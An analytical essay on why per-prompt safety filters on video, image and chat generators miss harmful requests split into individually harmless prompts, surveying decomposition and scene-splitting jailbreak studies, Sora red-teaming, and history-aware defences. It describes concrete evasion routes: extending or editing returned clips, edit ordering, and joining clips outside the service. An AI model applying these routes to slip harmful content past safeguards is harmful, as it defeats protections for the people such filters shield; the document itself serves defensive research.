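The picture of the two candidates and the text about a hug arrived in one request, so a filter that checked them together could have detected the problem. The parts of a split request arrive at different times, and a per-prompt check evaluates each part alone. No per-prompt check, however accurate, can stop every split request without also blocking acceptable videos, and this can be proved in a few lines.

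### The argument, with fireworks

Suppose a service forbids videos of people lighting fireworks indoors. Users make a video from two prompts, and the second continues the scene from the first.

| First prompt | Second prompt | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A family sits in a living room | They start a board game | Acceptable |
| A family stands in a garden at night | Someone lights a firework | Acceptable |
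| A family sits in a living room | Someone lights a firework | Forbidden |

A per-prompt check allows a sequence if and only if it passes every prompt in the sequence. It must therefore pass the living-room prompt to allow the board game, and the firework prompt to allow the garden display. Because its verdict on a prompt is the same wherever the prompt occurs, it also allows the forbidden sequence, which consists of those two prompts. This proof applies to any per-prompt check, from a crude blocklist to a language model that understands every prompt perfectly.

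Checking prompts separately is enough only if every forbidden sequence contains at least one prompt that never occurs in an acceptable sequence. A check can then block exactly those prompts and make no mistakes. But if every prompt in a forbidden sequence also occurs in some acceptable sequence, any per-prompt check that passes all the acceptable sequences must also pass the forbidden one.

Real checks make mistakes, and some give different results for the same prompt at different times, but this hardly weakens the result. If a check passes each of the two acceptable sequences at least 99% of the time, it passes each of their prompts at least 99% of the time, and so it passes the forbidden pair at least 98% of the time. It passes a forbidden sequence of *n* prompts at least 1 − *ne* of the time, where *e* is the highest rate at which it blocks the acceptable sequences containing those prompts.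 This guarantee weakens as *n* grows, but a check that stops long forbidden sequences only by occasionally blocking prompts at random will stop equally long acceptable ones just as often.

Computer security researchers have studied the same limit in programs that request access to files or networks. Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, sorts security rules by how much information a monitor must store to enforce them. The smallest class contains the rules enforceable by a "memoryless" monitor, which keeps no record of past events and so always gives the same event the same verdict. This class excludes rules such as "b should be disallowed if a has already occurred", one of Fong's examples. It also excludes the rule that a consultant may advise either of two competing companies but not both, because the monitor must store which companies the consultant has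 already dealt with, though not in what order.

Checking the fireworks rule takes a little more memory, because a video can move between places. The video is forbidden if the scene moves from the garden to the living room before someone lights a firework, but acceptable if it moves from the living room to the garden. The earlier prompts are the same in both cases, so a list of them without their order wouldn't be enough to distinguish the two videos.

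The principle predates this work. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), on classified information, lets US officials classify a collection of unclassified items if the collection reveals a sensitive connection that the individual items don't. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) uses a single rule to show that two facts can each be safe alone but together imply something forbidden. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves an equivalent result for AI systems built from several components, and acknowledges that the mathematical observation is not new.

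### The price of blocking a part

The service could block the firework prompt. Suppose that 10,000 sequences contain it and 20 of them are forbidden. Blocking the prompt stops all 20 but also blocks 9,980 acceptable videos, or 499 for every forbidden one. By the threshold rule given earlier, this makes sense only if letting one indoor firework through is more than 499 times as bad as refusing one garden display. Few people would think that about fireworks, but a service might think it about its most serious categories. For those, it could be right to block a prompt even though most sequences containing it are acceptable.

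Blocking the living-room prompt instead would stop the same 20 videos but wrongly block a larger number of acceptable ones, since people film all sorts of things in living rooms. Blocking the firework prompt only some of the time doesn't help either. If the service blocks it at random half the time, it stops about 10 forbidden sequences and wrongly blocks about 4,990 acceptable ones, so the ratio is still 499 to one.

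A better classifier doesn't change the ratio either, because the text of the firework prompt is identical in all 10,000 sequences. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that, for language models too, better classification of the current request alone can't resolve the ambiguity. The check needs information from outside the prompt, such as where the previous prompt set the scene. Even that may only reduce the problem. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), on the misuse of AI agents for cyber attacks, reports that comparing requests with earlier ones helped but didn't solve the problem.

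An ordinary filter test would not reveal this gap, because it checks prompts one at a time. The tester would mark the filter correct for passing "someone lights a firework", since that prompt is acceptable on its own. The filter could score 100% recall with no wrong blocks on this test and still pass all 20 forbidden sequences.

### The case of language models

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model's filter as a function that returns a text unchanged if it belongs to a set of permissible texts, and otherwise returns a permissible replacement, such as a refusal. The paper argues that this guarantees every text the user receives is permissible, but not everything the user can build from those texts.

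In the paper's notation, an impermissible whole *w* equals *S*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ), where *e*₁ to *e*ₙ are permissible parts and *S* is the structure that joins them. When a user requests each part in a separate conversation, the filter checks that part without access to the other parts or the structure.

The paper also gives two reasons why a filter may misjudge a single text. No general method can determine what every possible computer program will do, so no filter can reliably decide whether a program is permissible. A filter also can't judge an output whose real meaning only the user can recover. Ball, Gluch and colleagues add that filtering harmful prompts is computationally difficult. These obstacles limit a filter's accuracy, but the argument about parts applies even to a filter that never misjudges a text, so improving accuracy won't close the gap.

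Glukhov and colleagues discuss practical limits to this argument. The user has to know the structure and which parts to ask for. A model that can output single letters could in principle spell out any forbidden text, but a user who knows which letters to request already has the text. Splitting a request is useful only when the parts are big enough to save the user some work and still look harmless enough to pass the filter.

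That limit protects video services less. It may take expertise to know how the parts of a complex program fit together, but anyone can work out that a living room and a firework make an indoor firework. And when a user extends or edits a clip, the service itself combines the parts. But the service can then run an output check on the combined result, whereas a language-model company may never receive the text that a user assembles from separate answers.

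In *Position*, a revised version of the argument, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that they concentrate on the worst case. They also leave out what they call "global" methods, which judge several inputs and outputs together. They expected these to remain vulnerable to split requests too, but didn't analyse them in detail. The paper is therefore strong evidence against relying on separate checks, but much weaker evidence against checks that also consider earlier inputs and outputs.

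In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) study cases where each part contributes a little harm instead of none. They measure how far an answer moves a user toward knowing something impermissible. If a filter limits this to *ε* per answer, *k* answers can contribute up to *kε*, plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. A strict limit on each answer therefore doesn't keep the total low unless something also limits the number of answers.

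The paper analyses a defence that withholds answers at random. If the most revealing answer contributes ten times the allowed amount, the filter can return a real answer only one time in ten. Harmless users lose nine-tenths of the benefit too. Video has no agreed unit for such contributions, so a provider couldn't use the formula directly. But this loss has the same cause as the 9,980 wrong blocks, since the filter has to treat harmless and harmful users alike.

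Glukhov and colleagues compare this with the history of data privacy. Organisations once tried to make records anonymous by removing names, until researchers showed that the remaining details, each harmless by itself, could still identify a person when combined.

### When the argument doesn't apply

The proof is valid, but how much it matters for a real service depends on three premises: that the parts are usually harmless on their own, that the last prompt doesn't have to mention the harmful content, and that the model carries over content from earlier prompts.

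A lot of disallowed content includes something that a filter can recognize in a single prompt. A user who wants graphic gore, for example, will usually have to ask for blood or wounds at some point, and a per-prompt check can block that request. The more suspicious a prompt is, the smaller the share of blocks that are wrong. If 9,000 of the 10,000 sequences containing a prompt were forbidden, blocking it would cause one wrong block for every nine correct ones, and most services would accept that.

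Checking each prompt separately misses the most when a rule is about a combination, such as who does something, where, or in what order. Miao and colleagues' benchmark has three such categories under temporal risk. Misinformation often depends on combinations too, since a false news clip can consist entirely of ordinary scenes.

Spera gives a rough idea of how common such combinations are elsewhere. In 42.6% of 900 records of AI systems using several tools, at least one step needed two or more earlier results at once. The tasks were harmless and unrelated to video. The figure makes it plausible that combinations matter often, but a provider would have to examine its own traffic to learn how many of its forbidden videos are made up of innocent parts.

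When a request is split across prompts, the last prompt doesn't have to name the harm. According to Google's *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash*, users describe the change they want, and the model preserves the parts of the video they want to keep. If the video already shows a living room, "someone lights a firework" is a complete instruction. If the user had to write "someone lights a firework in the living room", splitting the request would achieve nothing, because that prompt is forbidden by itself.

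A short instruction may not produce the forbidden result, though. Most fireworks in a model's training videos are presumably outdoors, so the model might move the family into the garden. A user who wanted the fireworks indoors would have to say so, and the filter could block that prompt.

Some kinds of harmful video nearly always require explicit text. Ma and colleagues compared a text filter with one that examines the starting image, and the text filter did better on self-harm, privacy and sexual content. They expected this because harmful videos in those categories often rely on a malicious instruction in the prompt. Requests split across prompts should therefore be less of a problem in those categories than for rules about place or context.

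Automatic rewriting can also put the missing words back. If the rewriter has access to the earlier clip, it may expand the short instruction into a full description of a firework in a living room. A filter that runs after the rewriter would then check the whole forbidden request. Its result would depend on the earlier clip as well as the user's prompt, so it would not be a per-prompt check as defined here.

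Services differ a lot in how much of an earlier clip the model uses when it extends a video. Sora used the whole clip. Veo 3.1 generates each extension from the final second of the previous clip (Fortin, Cobo and Vernade, 2025, *Introducing Veo 3.1 and new creative capabilities in the Gemini API*). Suppose the first prompt describes a living room and the second asks for a firework to go off. With Veo 3.1, the living room affects the extension only if it appears in that final second. If the camera has already turned to the night sky outside the window, the firework will probably go off there.

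According to Google Cloud's *Extend videos*, Gemini Omni uses up to the last 10 seconds of a video to extend it, then joins the new part to no more than the last 30 seconds of the input, cutting anything older. If a user starts with a 10-second clip and keeps extending the result by 10 seconds, the fourth extension removes the opening clip. A check that still counted the opening prompt could block the video over something it no longer contains.

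Viewers may see the content of separate prompts together even when the model uses little of the earlier video. Veo can extend a 30-second clip by 7 seconds and return all 37 seconds, although it works from only one second of the original. Joining scenes this way doesn't break the fireworks rule, which allows a living-room scene followed by a garden display, but it can break a rule against misleading footage, because viewers connect scenes that follow each other.

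These premises fail for many sequences, so the proof doesn't show how large the gap is. It needs only one forbidden sequence whose parts are each innocent on their own and that the model will actually turn into a video. OpenAI's outside testers reached disallowed content on Sora by building on earlier clips, which suggests that such sequences exist in practice. Experiments are needed to measure how common they are.

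### What the provider can see in four cases

In the fireworks example, the second prompt continues a video. Users can also combine a living room and a firework in other ways, and the provider has very different information depending on the method.

| How the scenes come together | Text a per-prompt check reads at one time | What else the provider has |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt describes both scenes | All of it | Any picture or video sent with the prompt |
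| A second prompt extends the video | Only the second prompt | The earlier clip, and the first prompt if the service stored it |
| An instruction edits a returned clip | Only the instruction | The clip, and the earlier exchange if the service stored it |
| The user joins two clips with other software | The prompt for one clip | Two separate requests, but no record of the joining |

When one prompt describes the whole scene, the filter reads all the text, so the proof doesn't apply. A per-prompt check can block a prompt that puts the firework in the living room and still pass prompts that mention only the firework or only the living room. When it fails, it has missed what the text implies, as with the butcher's shop and the power cut. Better language understanding can help.

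A text filter can detect harm that appears late in a video if the prompt describes it. Cao and colleagues call a prompt that opens on an ordinary scene and turns harmful later "the condition a prompt filter cannot see", but their own results don't support such a strong statement. In the test described earlier, the unsafe prompts included the words for the harm, and the text filter blocked nearly all of them, whether the harm came first or late.

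A storyboard whose texts arrive together also avoids this gap, unless the service checks each shot's text separately.

**Successive prompts for one video.** The provider always has the existing clip as well as the new prompt, because the model can't continue a clip without receiving it. With Gemini Omni, a customer sends the text and the video in the same request. The service therefore has the video of the living room when it judges the firework prompt, even if its text filter ignores the video.

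The earlier prompt may not be available, because Google Cloud lets customers opt out of having the exchange stored. The uploaded clip could also have come from another company's model or from a phone, in which case Google never received a prompt for it. A check would still find the living room if it examined the clip instead of old prompts.

Much of this also applies when a user edits a returned clip, since the user either sends the clip again or refers to a stored exchange. But an edit changes existing frames, so the combined content can appear within a single frame. This makes the result clearer for the fireworks rule, because the firework is in the room and an output check could find it without comparing different parts of the video.

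Edits also make the history harder to interpret. A user can replace the living room with a garden and then add a firework, which is acceptable even though the living-room prompt is still in the record. Another user could start with a firework in the garden and then change the background to a living room. That last prompt doesn't mention the firework, but it completes the forbidden video. The provider has to know what the clip contains after each edit, because neither the latest prompt nor a plain list of all the prompts is enough to show whether the video is allowed.

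**Clips joined outside the service.** A user might request a clip of a family in a living room on Monday and one of a garden firework on Thursday, then edit them together at home. The provider receives two acceptable prompts and produces two acceptable clips. The user might also send the requests to different companies, so no provider has both.

Sun and colleagues prove a matching result for language models. The service's records can be identical whether or not someone combines the answers elsewhere, so no rule based on those records can distinguish the two cases. Even a complete history of requests doesn't solve this, because it doesn't show the answers being combined. The service could refuse anyone who asks for both a living room clip and a firework clip, but many of those people have no plan to join the two.

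It is less clear here that the finished video breaks the rule. If the user places one clip after the other, no frame shows a firework indoors, though a cut from the family to a burning fuse might suggest it. A rule about what the frames show would allow the joined video. A rule against deceptive news footage could forbid a similar cut, because the order of the clips can create a false impression. To show the firework inside the room, the user would have to combine the images with other software, which would then produce the forbidden frames. The original video service can check only what it receives and generates, so the first outside party able to examine the joined video may be the website where the user posts it.

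## What experiments show about divided and changing requests

No published experiment seems to have split requests for forbidden videos over several prompts and counted how many got past a filter that checks each prompt separately. In one similar study, the request changes while the video is playing, but the new request may be harmful by itself. In others, the parts are harmless but arrive together. The only large test with harmless parts sent one at a time used still images. Nobody seems to have tested clips that a user joins outside the service.

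### Requests that change while the video plays

The mid-stream experiment is part of the November 2026 study of live video by Cao and colleagues. They started 360 videos from harmless prompts on Self-Forcing, the open model they used in their other tests. They replaced the prompt at the second or third of the seven chunks, using an unsafe request in 240 videos and another harmless one in 120. This corresponds to the case in the last section where a second prompt extends a video, except that here the video does not stop between prompts.

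The harm judge found harm in 33.8% of the videos after an unsafe switch and in 5.0% after a harmless one. Most of the harm therefore came from the new request rather than from the disruption of changing prompts.

Cao and colleagues also compared exposure under different defences. Their own guard checks the numbers the generator computes while making each chunk. If these look suspicious, it calls a slower but more accurate video language model to examine the chunk itself.

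| Defence | Average exposure after a switch |
|---|---|
| None | 10.93 frames |
| Video model on randomly chosen chunks, at the guard's cost | 9.66 frames |
| The study's guard | 6.63 frames |
| Image checker, two frames a second | 4.02 frames |
| Video model on every chunk | 1.48 frames |

The guard removed only 39% of the exposure here, compared with about 95% when the request was unsafe from the start. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the generator's memory of earlier frames. After a switch, that memory still holds the harmless opening, so the pictures change before the internal numbers do. The guard cut exposure to violence from 16.10 frames to 6.87, but exposure to pornography only from 16.73 to 12.96. Running the video model on every chunk worked much better because that model examines the pictures.

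These results provide very little evidence about how well per-prompt checks work. The experiment models a filter that checks only the opening request, so all 240 unsafe replacements get past it by design. A per-prompt check would also check each replacement, but Cao and colleagues don't report how many it would have blocked. The text filter blocked 97.9% of the unsafe prompts in their main test, so if the replacements were equally explicit, a per-prompt check would have blocked nearly all of them. The 33.8% results from not checking new instructions at all, and a live service can avoid much of it by running its ordinary filter every time the text changes.

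The 33.8% also depends on how well the model follows a new prompt, and Self-Forcing does this poorly. In *Residual Guidance for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation*, Park, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested it on 100 harmless prompt switches, each halfway through a 10-second video. In 80 of them, the requested change never appeared. For instance, a white bear that should have turned black stayed white. Even LongLive, a model designed to accept new prompts during generation, failed to make the requested change in 64 of the 100.

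Park and colleagues traced the problem to the earlier frames. With those frames in memory, a new prompt shifted Self-Forcing's first rough prediction of the next chunk only 18% as far as it did without them. Updating the stored text didn't fix this in LongLive, so the frames themselves were limiting the video's response to the new prompt.

When someone splits a request across prompts, the living room from the first prompt will probably stay in the video, but the firework from the second may never go off. Providers shouldn't count on this failure for protection, because it is a defect they want to fix. For changes to a single attribute, Park and colleagues' method raised the average share of successful switches across seven models from 21% to 58% and slowed generation by only 6%. A model that follows harmless changes more reliably will presumably also follow harmful ones more reliably.

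### Building on a returned clip

Sora's testers succeeded by building on earlier clips, which is better evidence that a sequence can work where a single prompt fails. OpenAI gave outside testers in nine countries access to the product from September to December 2024, and they tested more than 15,000 generations. After many attempts, they would choose the most concerning clip and use it as the starting material for the disallowed content. The finding applies to extending or editing a returned clip.

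OpenAI gives no success rate, so the finding shows that this could happen but not how often. It is also an imperfect example of the fireworks argument, because the testers picked their starting clip for being already concerning, whereas the living room in the argument is innocent. Some of their success may have come from generating many clips and keeping the worst, which works even against a service that allows no editing.

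The testers also worked with several versions of the safeguards, some unfinished. OpenAI used the results to tighten its filters before launch, including those meant to stop people from turning an acceptable upload into something prohibited. It didn't publish a repeat of the test on the finished product.

### Several scenes in one prompt

*Jailbreaking on Text-to-Video Models via Scene Splitting Strategy* (2025) reports that dividing a harmful narrative into milder scenes raised attack success on five commercial services to between 68.6% and 84.1%. The paper treats the scenes as parts of one prompt, so the service received the whole story at once and the proof doesn't apply.

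A matched test from September 2026 found almost no advantage. Cao, Guo and colleagues took 123 harmful targets from *T2VSafetyBench* and wrote each as a single prompt in four different wordings. They generated four clips per wording on LTX-Video, an open model, and measured attack success. The automated search in the last row chose its prompts using different seeds.

| Wording | Success on any of four seeds | Success per clip | Success on any of four seeds if the output check reads every frame |
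|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified prompt | 13.8% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| One paraphrase | 13.8% | 3.9% | 8.9% |
| Scene splitting | 16.3% | 5.1% | 7.3% |
| Automated search | 21.1% | 7.5% | 16.3% |

Scene splitting succeeded on 20 targets and the unmodified prompt on 17. Cao, Guo and colleagues report significance tests comparing each wording with the automated search, but not these two wordings with each other. The same kind of test for this pair gives a p-value of at least 0.25, however much the two sets of successes overlap. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the two wordings worked equally well, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The unmodified prompt did slightly better on the other two measures.

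This doesn't rule out a modest benefit from splitting. Only 52 of the 123 targets involved harmful sequences of actions, and both wordings succeeded only on those. Even the automated search, with 26 successes, didn't beat the unmodified prompt by a statistically significant margin.

The bigger limitation is the text filter, the nearly inactive word blocklist described earlier. It already let 96% of requests through, so milder wording could do little to get more past it. The comparison therefore mainly tests the output check, which examined 8 of each clip's 97 frames. The target requests were also already worded euphemistically, which left little for splitting to soften. A commercial service with a stricter text filter could well give a different result.

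Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this explanation in *Multi2AV-Safety*. They tested requests that combined text, pictures, sound and video. In 725 of these requests, they divided a harmful event into ordered fragments so that each input was harmless by itself, though all the inputs still arrived together. Three experts judged every output, and the table gives the attack success rates.

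| Generator | Direct requests | Requests divided over time |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0, a commercial service with safeguards | 31.18% | 42.07% |
| LTX-2, open model | 96.22% | 88.00% |
| MiniMax-H3, open model | 82.06% | 59.52% |
| daVinci-MagiHuman, open model | 88.49% | 70.77% |

Dividing the event lowered success on all three open models, probably because a generator doesn't always assemble the fragments into the intended event. On Seedance 2.0, the only one of the four with commercial safeguards, it raised success by about 11 percentage points, probably because the divided requests got past the safeguards often enough to make up for the failed videos. But the direct and divided requests used different scenarios, so some of the difference may come from their content.

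Two existing safety models also had trouble with the divided requests, even though they received every input. Recall fell from 73.82% to 48.83% for one and from 85.93% to 52.14% for the other. Jiang and colleagues then trained their own model to recognise several kinds of disguised request, including this one, and it caught 91.72%. It also wrongly flagged 8.55% of 550 harmless requests, which would be a lot for a working service, though the two older models wrongly flagged more.

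### Parts submitted one at a time

The best evidence on harmless parts that arrive separately comes from picture stories. In *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) ran 4,950 chat sessions on five commercial image models from Google and OpenAI. In each session, they requested two to five pictures, one prompt at a time. Each prompt described an apparently ordinary scene, but the finished sequence conveyed a hateful message. If a model refused, the researchers tried the identical prompt once more before giving up.

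Depending on the model, 2.2% to 6.2% of sessions failed to produce every picture, and some of those failures may have been technical faults. Human annotators judged 80.4% to 99.0% of the completed stories hateful. Counting the failed sessions, about 79% to 94% of attempts produced a complete hateful story. The two models with the lowest rates often garbled the Chinese writing inside the pictures, which destroyed the message, so their lower rates don't indicate stronger safeguards.

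This is close to what the proof predicts, even in the case most favorable to the provider. Each session kept the earlier prompts and pictures because the model needed them to draw the same characters again, so the services had the whole story and still rarely stopped it. When Leng and colleagues gave a separate language model all the prompts so far, it caught 107 of 110 hateful stories, so the text usually contained enough evidence to detect them.

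However, their main results don't include the same language model reading one prompt at a time, so they can't show how much of its success came from the history. Some prompts may also have been less innocent than intended. In one printed example, the last prompt includes a remark that sounds hostile even without the earlier scenes, and a careful per-prompt check might have blocked it. The researchers also didn't request the same stories in a single prompt, which would have shown how much splitting them helped.

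Research on chat assistants does include that comparison. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) describes giving three assistants the same harmful aims, either in one query or spread over a simulated conversation. All three produced much more harmful answers in the conversations. But the simulated user could respond to the assistant's previous answer, so the increase reflects persistence and adaptation as well as splitting.

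Neither result gives a rate that a video provider could use. A chat assistant answers each message more or less as written, and the image models drew nearly every picture the researchers asked for, but a video model may ignore a second prompt that passed the filter. Self-Forcing ignored 80 of 100 harmless changes. A test on video would have to record whether the filter stopped a sequence or the model failed to make it, since model failures will become rarer as the models improve.

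## Checking a sequence of prompts together

In Leng and colleagues' test, a language model that read every prompt so far caught nearly all the hateful picture stories. A video service can give its text filter the same history. The proof that no per-prompt check can separate an indoor firework from a garden display doesn't apply to such a filter, because it checks prompts together. The service still has to decide what history to keep and how to use it, and some obvious choices would miss the indoor firework.

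### Reading all the prompts as one text

The simplest design stores the text of every prompt for a video, in order. When a new prompt arrives, the service adds it to the earlier ones and runs its ordinary filter on the whole text. In the fireworks example, the first prompt describes a family sitting in a living room, and the filter passes it. The second prompt is "Someone lights a firework". The filter checks the two prompts together and blocks the second, because together they describe the forbidden video. If the family had been standing in a garden, the filter would have passed both.

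Checking prompts together works when a user extends a video or edits a returned clip, as long as the service has the earlier prompts. A clip uploaded from elsewhere comes without one. If a user joins two clips at home, the service has no reason to check the clips' prompts as one text. The method doesn't help with a request made in a single prompt, because the filter already has the full text.

The filter must still work out what the details imply together, which Cao and colleagues' filter often failed to do.

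Rereading the earlier prompts with each new one adds little delay. A ten-prompt session takes 55 prompt readings instead of ten, because the filter reads one prompt the first time, two the second, and so on. At the 0.04 seconds per prompt that Cao and colleagues measured, reading ten prompts takes about 0.4 seconds. A user waiting a minute for a clip wouldn't notice that, though a user steering live video might.

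Edits cause more trouble, because a list of prompts includes things that the user has since removed from the video.

### Keeping a running description of the scene

To handle edits, the service can store a short description of the place, people, objects and action currently in the video. After each prompt, a language model updates the description, and the filter checks the new version.

| Prompts, in order | Description after the last prompt | Verdict | What a filter reading the full list must work out |
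|---|---|---|---|
| A family sits in a living room. Someone lights a firework. | Family, living room, lit firework | Block | Nothing further |
| A family sits in a living room. Change the room to a garden. Someone lights a firework. | Family, garden, lit firework | Pass | The living room has gone |
| A family stands in a garden. Someone lights a firework. Change the garden to a living room. | Family, living room, lit firework | Block | The firework is still there |

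A capable language model would probably also get all three right from the full list. But after twenty edits it would have to work through all twenty, while updating a description takes one step per edit.

The description covers both edits and extensions. For an extension, it must record which things appear together, because a living room followed by a garden display is acceptable. It should also drop anything the service has cut from the video. Neither the description nor the list of prompts addresses clips joined outside the service.

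The model writes the description without information about which details will matter later, so it might leave out the power cut in the butcher's shop. Mistakes also persist. If each update is right 98% of the time and nothing corrects an error, then after ten updates the description is still right only about 82% of the time.

The video model may also fail to follow a prompt, as Self-Forcing often did. Suppose a user asks to change the living room to a garden and the room doesn't change. The description now has a garden, so the filter allows the firework, which goes off indoors. To prevent this, the service would have to run a video-reading model after every generation and update the description from the finished clip.

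TrajShield, the defence that predicted how an argument in a parking lot might develop, uses a similar description, but for a single prompt. It separates the action from what stays the same, such as the people and the place. It scores each stage of the action and each step from one stage to the next, so it can flag an escalation between two stages that are each acceptable. Zou and colleagues compared it with simpler defences on 700 unsafe prompts from Miao and colleagues' benchmark. The table gives attack success rates for three of the six models.

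| Defence | Pixverse 5.5 | Veo 3.1 | Sora 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 70.3% | 90.7% |
| Word blocklist | 62.3% | 58.7% | 82.4% |
| Toxic-BERT | 45.9% | 34.6% | 68.3% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 31.3% | 42.2% | 51.6% |
| TrajShield | 15.6% | 16.0% | 20.9% |

The average reduction of 52.44% is in percentage points. Across all six models, the success rate fell from about 70% to about 18%. Human annotators' results were within two points of the automatic judge's. Predicting the course of events seems to matter a good deal, since on another model, Kling, the success rate for gore was 20% with the full defence and 60% without the prediction step.

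Zou and colleagues don't report TrajShield's recall or how often it rewrites acceptable prompts. On 300 everyday prompts, videos made with TrajShield matched the text about as well as videos made without it. But everyday scenes are the least likely to trigger a rewrite, so this result doesn't show how TrajShield handles an acceptable but violent prompt, such as a director's request for a boxing match.

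The step score is the part most worth applying to sequences of prompts. The service wouldn't have to guess the stages, because the user supplies them one at a time. Zou and colleagues tested only single prompts, so the idea still needs to be tested on sequences.

### Reading the text together with a picture

If the user starts from an uploaded picture or clip, there may be no earlier text, so the filter has to check the new prompt together with the upload.

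Ma, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptGuard*, trained a small model to check a picture and its accompanying text together. The model combines the two into one numerical representation and compares it with 200 unsafe concepts, such as shooting. Its overall accuracy was 97.6%. On harmless text with an unsafe picture, it was right 94.4% of the time, compared with 50.0% for a text-only check, no better than guessing. In a further test on 100 unsafe requests, the defence also edited the picture and removed the detected concepts from the representation of the text, which reduced the share of harmful videos from 90% to 10%.

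These results are weaker evidence for joint reading than they look, because in every unsafe test case either the picture or the text was unsafe by itself. Two good separate checks could have caught every unsafe case, and a pair of separate checks in the same study reached 91.9% accuracy overall. The test had no cases in which a harmless picture and harmless text were unsafe only in combination, so it did not cover the problem in the fireworks example. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish missed harmful content from harmless content that was wrongly blocked.

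*VPA-Guard* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that case by studying pictures with marks, such as arrows and emoji, that some video models treat as instructions. The marks look innocuous in a still picture and the accompanying text is vague, so the harm depends on how the model interprets them together. Without a defence, between 74.8% (Veo 3.1) and 100% (Wan 2.7) of 452 unsafe requests succeeded.

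VPA-Guard looks up similar cases in a store that begins with 42 explained examples, and gives them to the video model as warnings. It reduced attack success by 44.2% on average, but nearly half of the attacks still worked. It did worst on marks that control the camera. It also made the models refuse 12.8% of harmless requests, or about six of the 45 in the test. The sample is small, but film-makers would probably not accept a refusal rate close to that.

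Commercial services already check images and text together. In its September 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI lists a safeguard that analyzes input images and prompts together and is meant to catch malicious edits. The card reports results only for all the safeguards combined, not for this check alone.

### Adding up risk scores

A service can also keep a running total of risk for each user. The filter scores each prompt, the service adds the score to the total, and it blocks or investigates when the total reaches a limit. The service needs to store only one number per user. The total can cover extensions, edits, and separate clips that the user might later join, because scores are added regardless of which video a prompt belonged to.

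*SafeDream* (2026), a defence for chat assistants, subtracts a baseline so that ordinary conversations don't slowly add up to an alarm. After turn *t*, the total is

*G*ₜ = max(0, *G*ₜ₋₁ + *Λ*ₜ − *κ*)

where *Λ*ₜ is the risk of that turn, expressed as log-odds, and *κ* is the average for harmless conversations. If every turn exceeds the average by 0.8 and the limit is 3, the alarm sounds on the fourth turn, at 3.2. The total can't fall below zero, so a long harmless history doesn't earn a user credit to spend later. When the total is high but still below the limit, *SafeDream* runs a closer check before deciding.

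Adding the prompts' scores doesn't help with the fireworks example, because the living room and the firework each score about the same as any harmless prompt and the total stays near zero. Addition also discards what the prompts were about, so the total doesn't distinguish a living room from a garden.

The running total may also add little when the prompts are openly suspicious. *HRGuard* (2026), a study of relationship manipulation in conversations with AI, compared a limit on single turns, a limit on the cumulative score, and both together. The results were essentially identical because the attackers' individual turns already scored well above the limits. A running total is useful when every prompt is slightly suspicious but none is bad enough to block. In video, an example might be a fight scene that gets a little bloodier with each edit.

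*Peak + Accumulation* (2026) gives fuller results for chat attacks. It scores each conversation by combining the worst turn with evidence from the other turns. This method caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations (1.20%). Harmless opening turns diluted the score in 15 of the 54 attacks it missed. About 5.5% of the test conversations were attacks. If one conversation in a thousand were an attack and the error rates stayed the same, about 7% of the flagged conversations would be attacks.

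### Tightening the threshold after a warning sign

The service can store a flag for each user instead of adding up scores. A blocked prompt or a borderline score sets the flag, and for some time afterwards the filter blocks that user's prompts at a lower score. OpenAI similarly applied stricter thresholds to Sora requests that mentioned a minor, but within a single request.

Lowering the threshold only after a warning can add very few wrong blocks. In the invented example used earlier, the middle threshold had 97% recall and wrongly blocked 1% of acceptable prompts, while the low one had 99% recall and wrongly blocked 3%. Suppose that 1% of acceptable prompts and 30% of disallowed ones follow a warning. Using the low threshold only for those prompts raises recall to 97.6% and the rate of wrong blocks to 1.02%. Using it for every prompt would triple the wrong blocks.

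However, only flagged users get the extra wrong blocks, and some of them did nothing wrong. If 3% of their acceptable prompts are blocked, a flagged user who submits ten more acceptable prompts has a 26% chance of another block, which might renew the flag. A director of fight scenes could remain flagged this way.

The flag applies to extensions, edits and later requests from the same account. It depends on an early prompt looking suspicious, so it also misses the fireworks example. Even after a warning, the filter needs some sign of harm in the next prompt, and "someone lights a firework" contains none unless the filter also has the scene's setting.

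A system can respond to a warning without blocking the request. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* describes a monitor for chat assistants that can pass a turn or choose among eleven interventions. These include adding a caveat, asking about the user's purpose, limiting the detail of the answer, steering toward a safer aim, and refusing. In one conversation printed in the paper, the monitor intervened on the two turns about covert surveillance and passed the rest, though one conversation is weak evidence of its error rate.

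Asking users to clarify their prompts could work better for video than for chat. A chat user can lie about why they want an answer and still get it. But if a video service asks where the firework goes off and adds the reply to the prompt, a user who falsely answers "in the garden" will probably get a video set in a garden instead of the one they wanted.

### Reviewing accounts over time

An account review covers everything a user has asked for over days or months, using the prompts, and perhaps clips, that the service stores from many sessions. It can find a living-room clip from Monday and a firework clip from Thursday, but it can't show whether the user plans to join them. A review makes more sense for repeated attempts at the same kind of disallowed content than for a single pair of harmless clips.

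Harmful prompts are harder to find in a long history. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested this with simulated users who had sent between 10 and 400 prompts to a language model. A monitor that reads only the most recent prompts, fewer than 100 in their tests, misses an earlier harmful step once enough harmless prompts have followed it. They instead kept each user's 30 most suspicious prompts and had a language model judge those together.

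The measure was the chance that the monitor ranks a randomly chosen harmful user above a harmless one, where guessing would score 50%. Judging the stored prompts together raised this from 71% to 86% with a large general model, but only from 76% to 79% with a smaller model trained to spot unsafe text. Mixing in many harmless prompts still raised the number of wrong flags considerably.

A video service can keep the prompts that produced the clip the user is now changing. This is better than keeping the most suspicious prompts, because that rule would discard the living room prompt.

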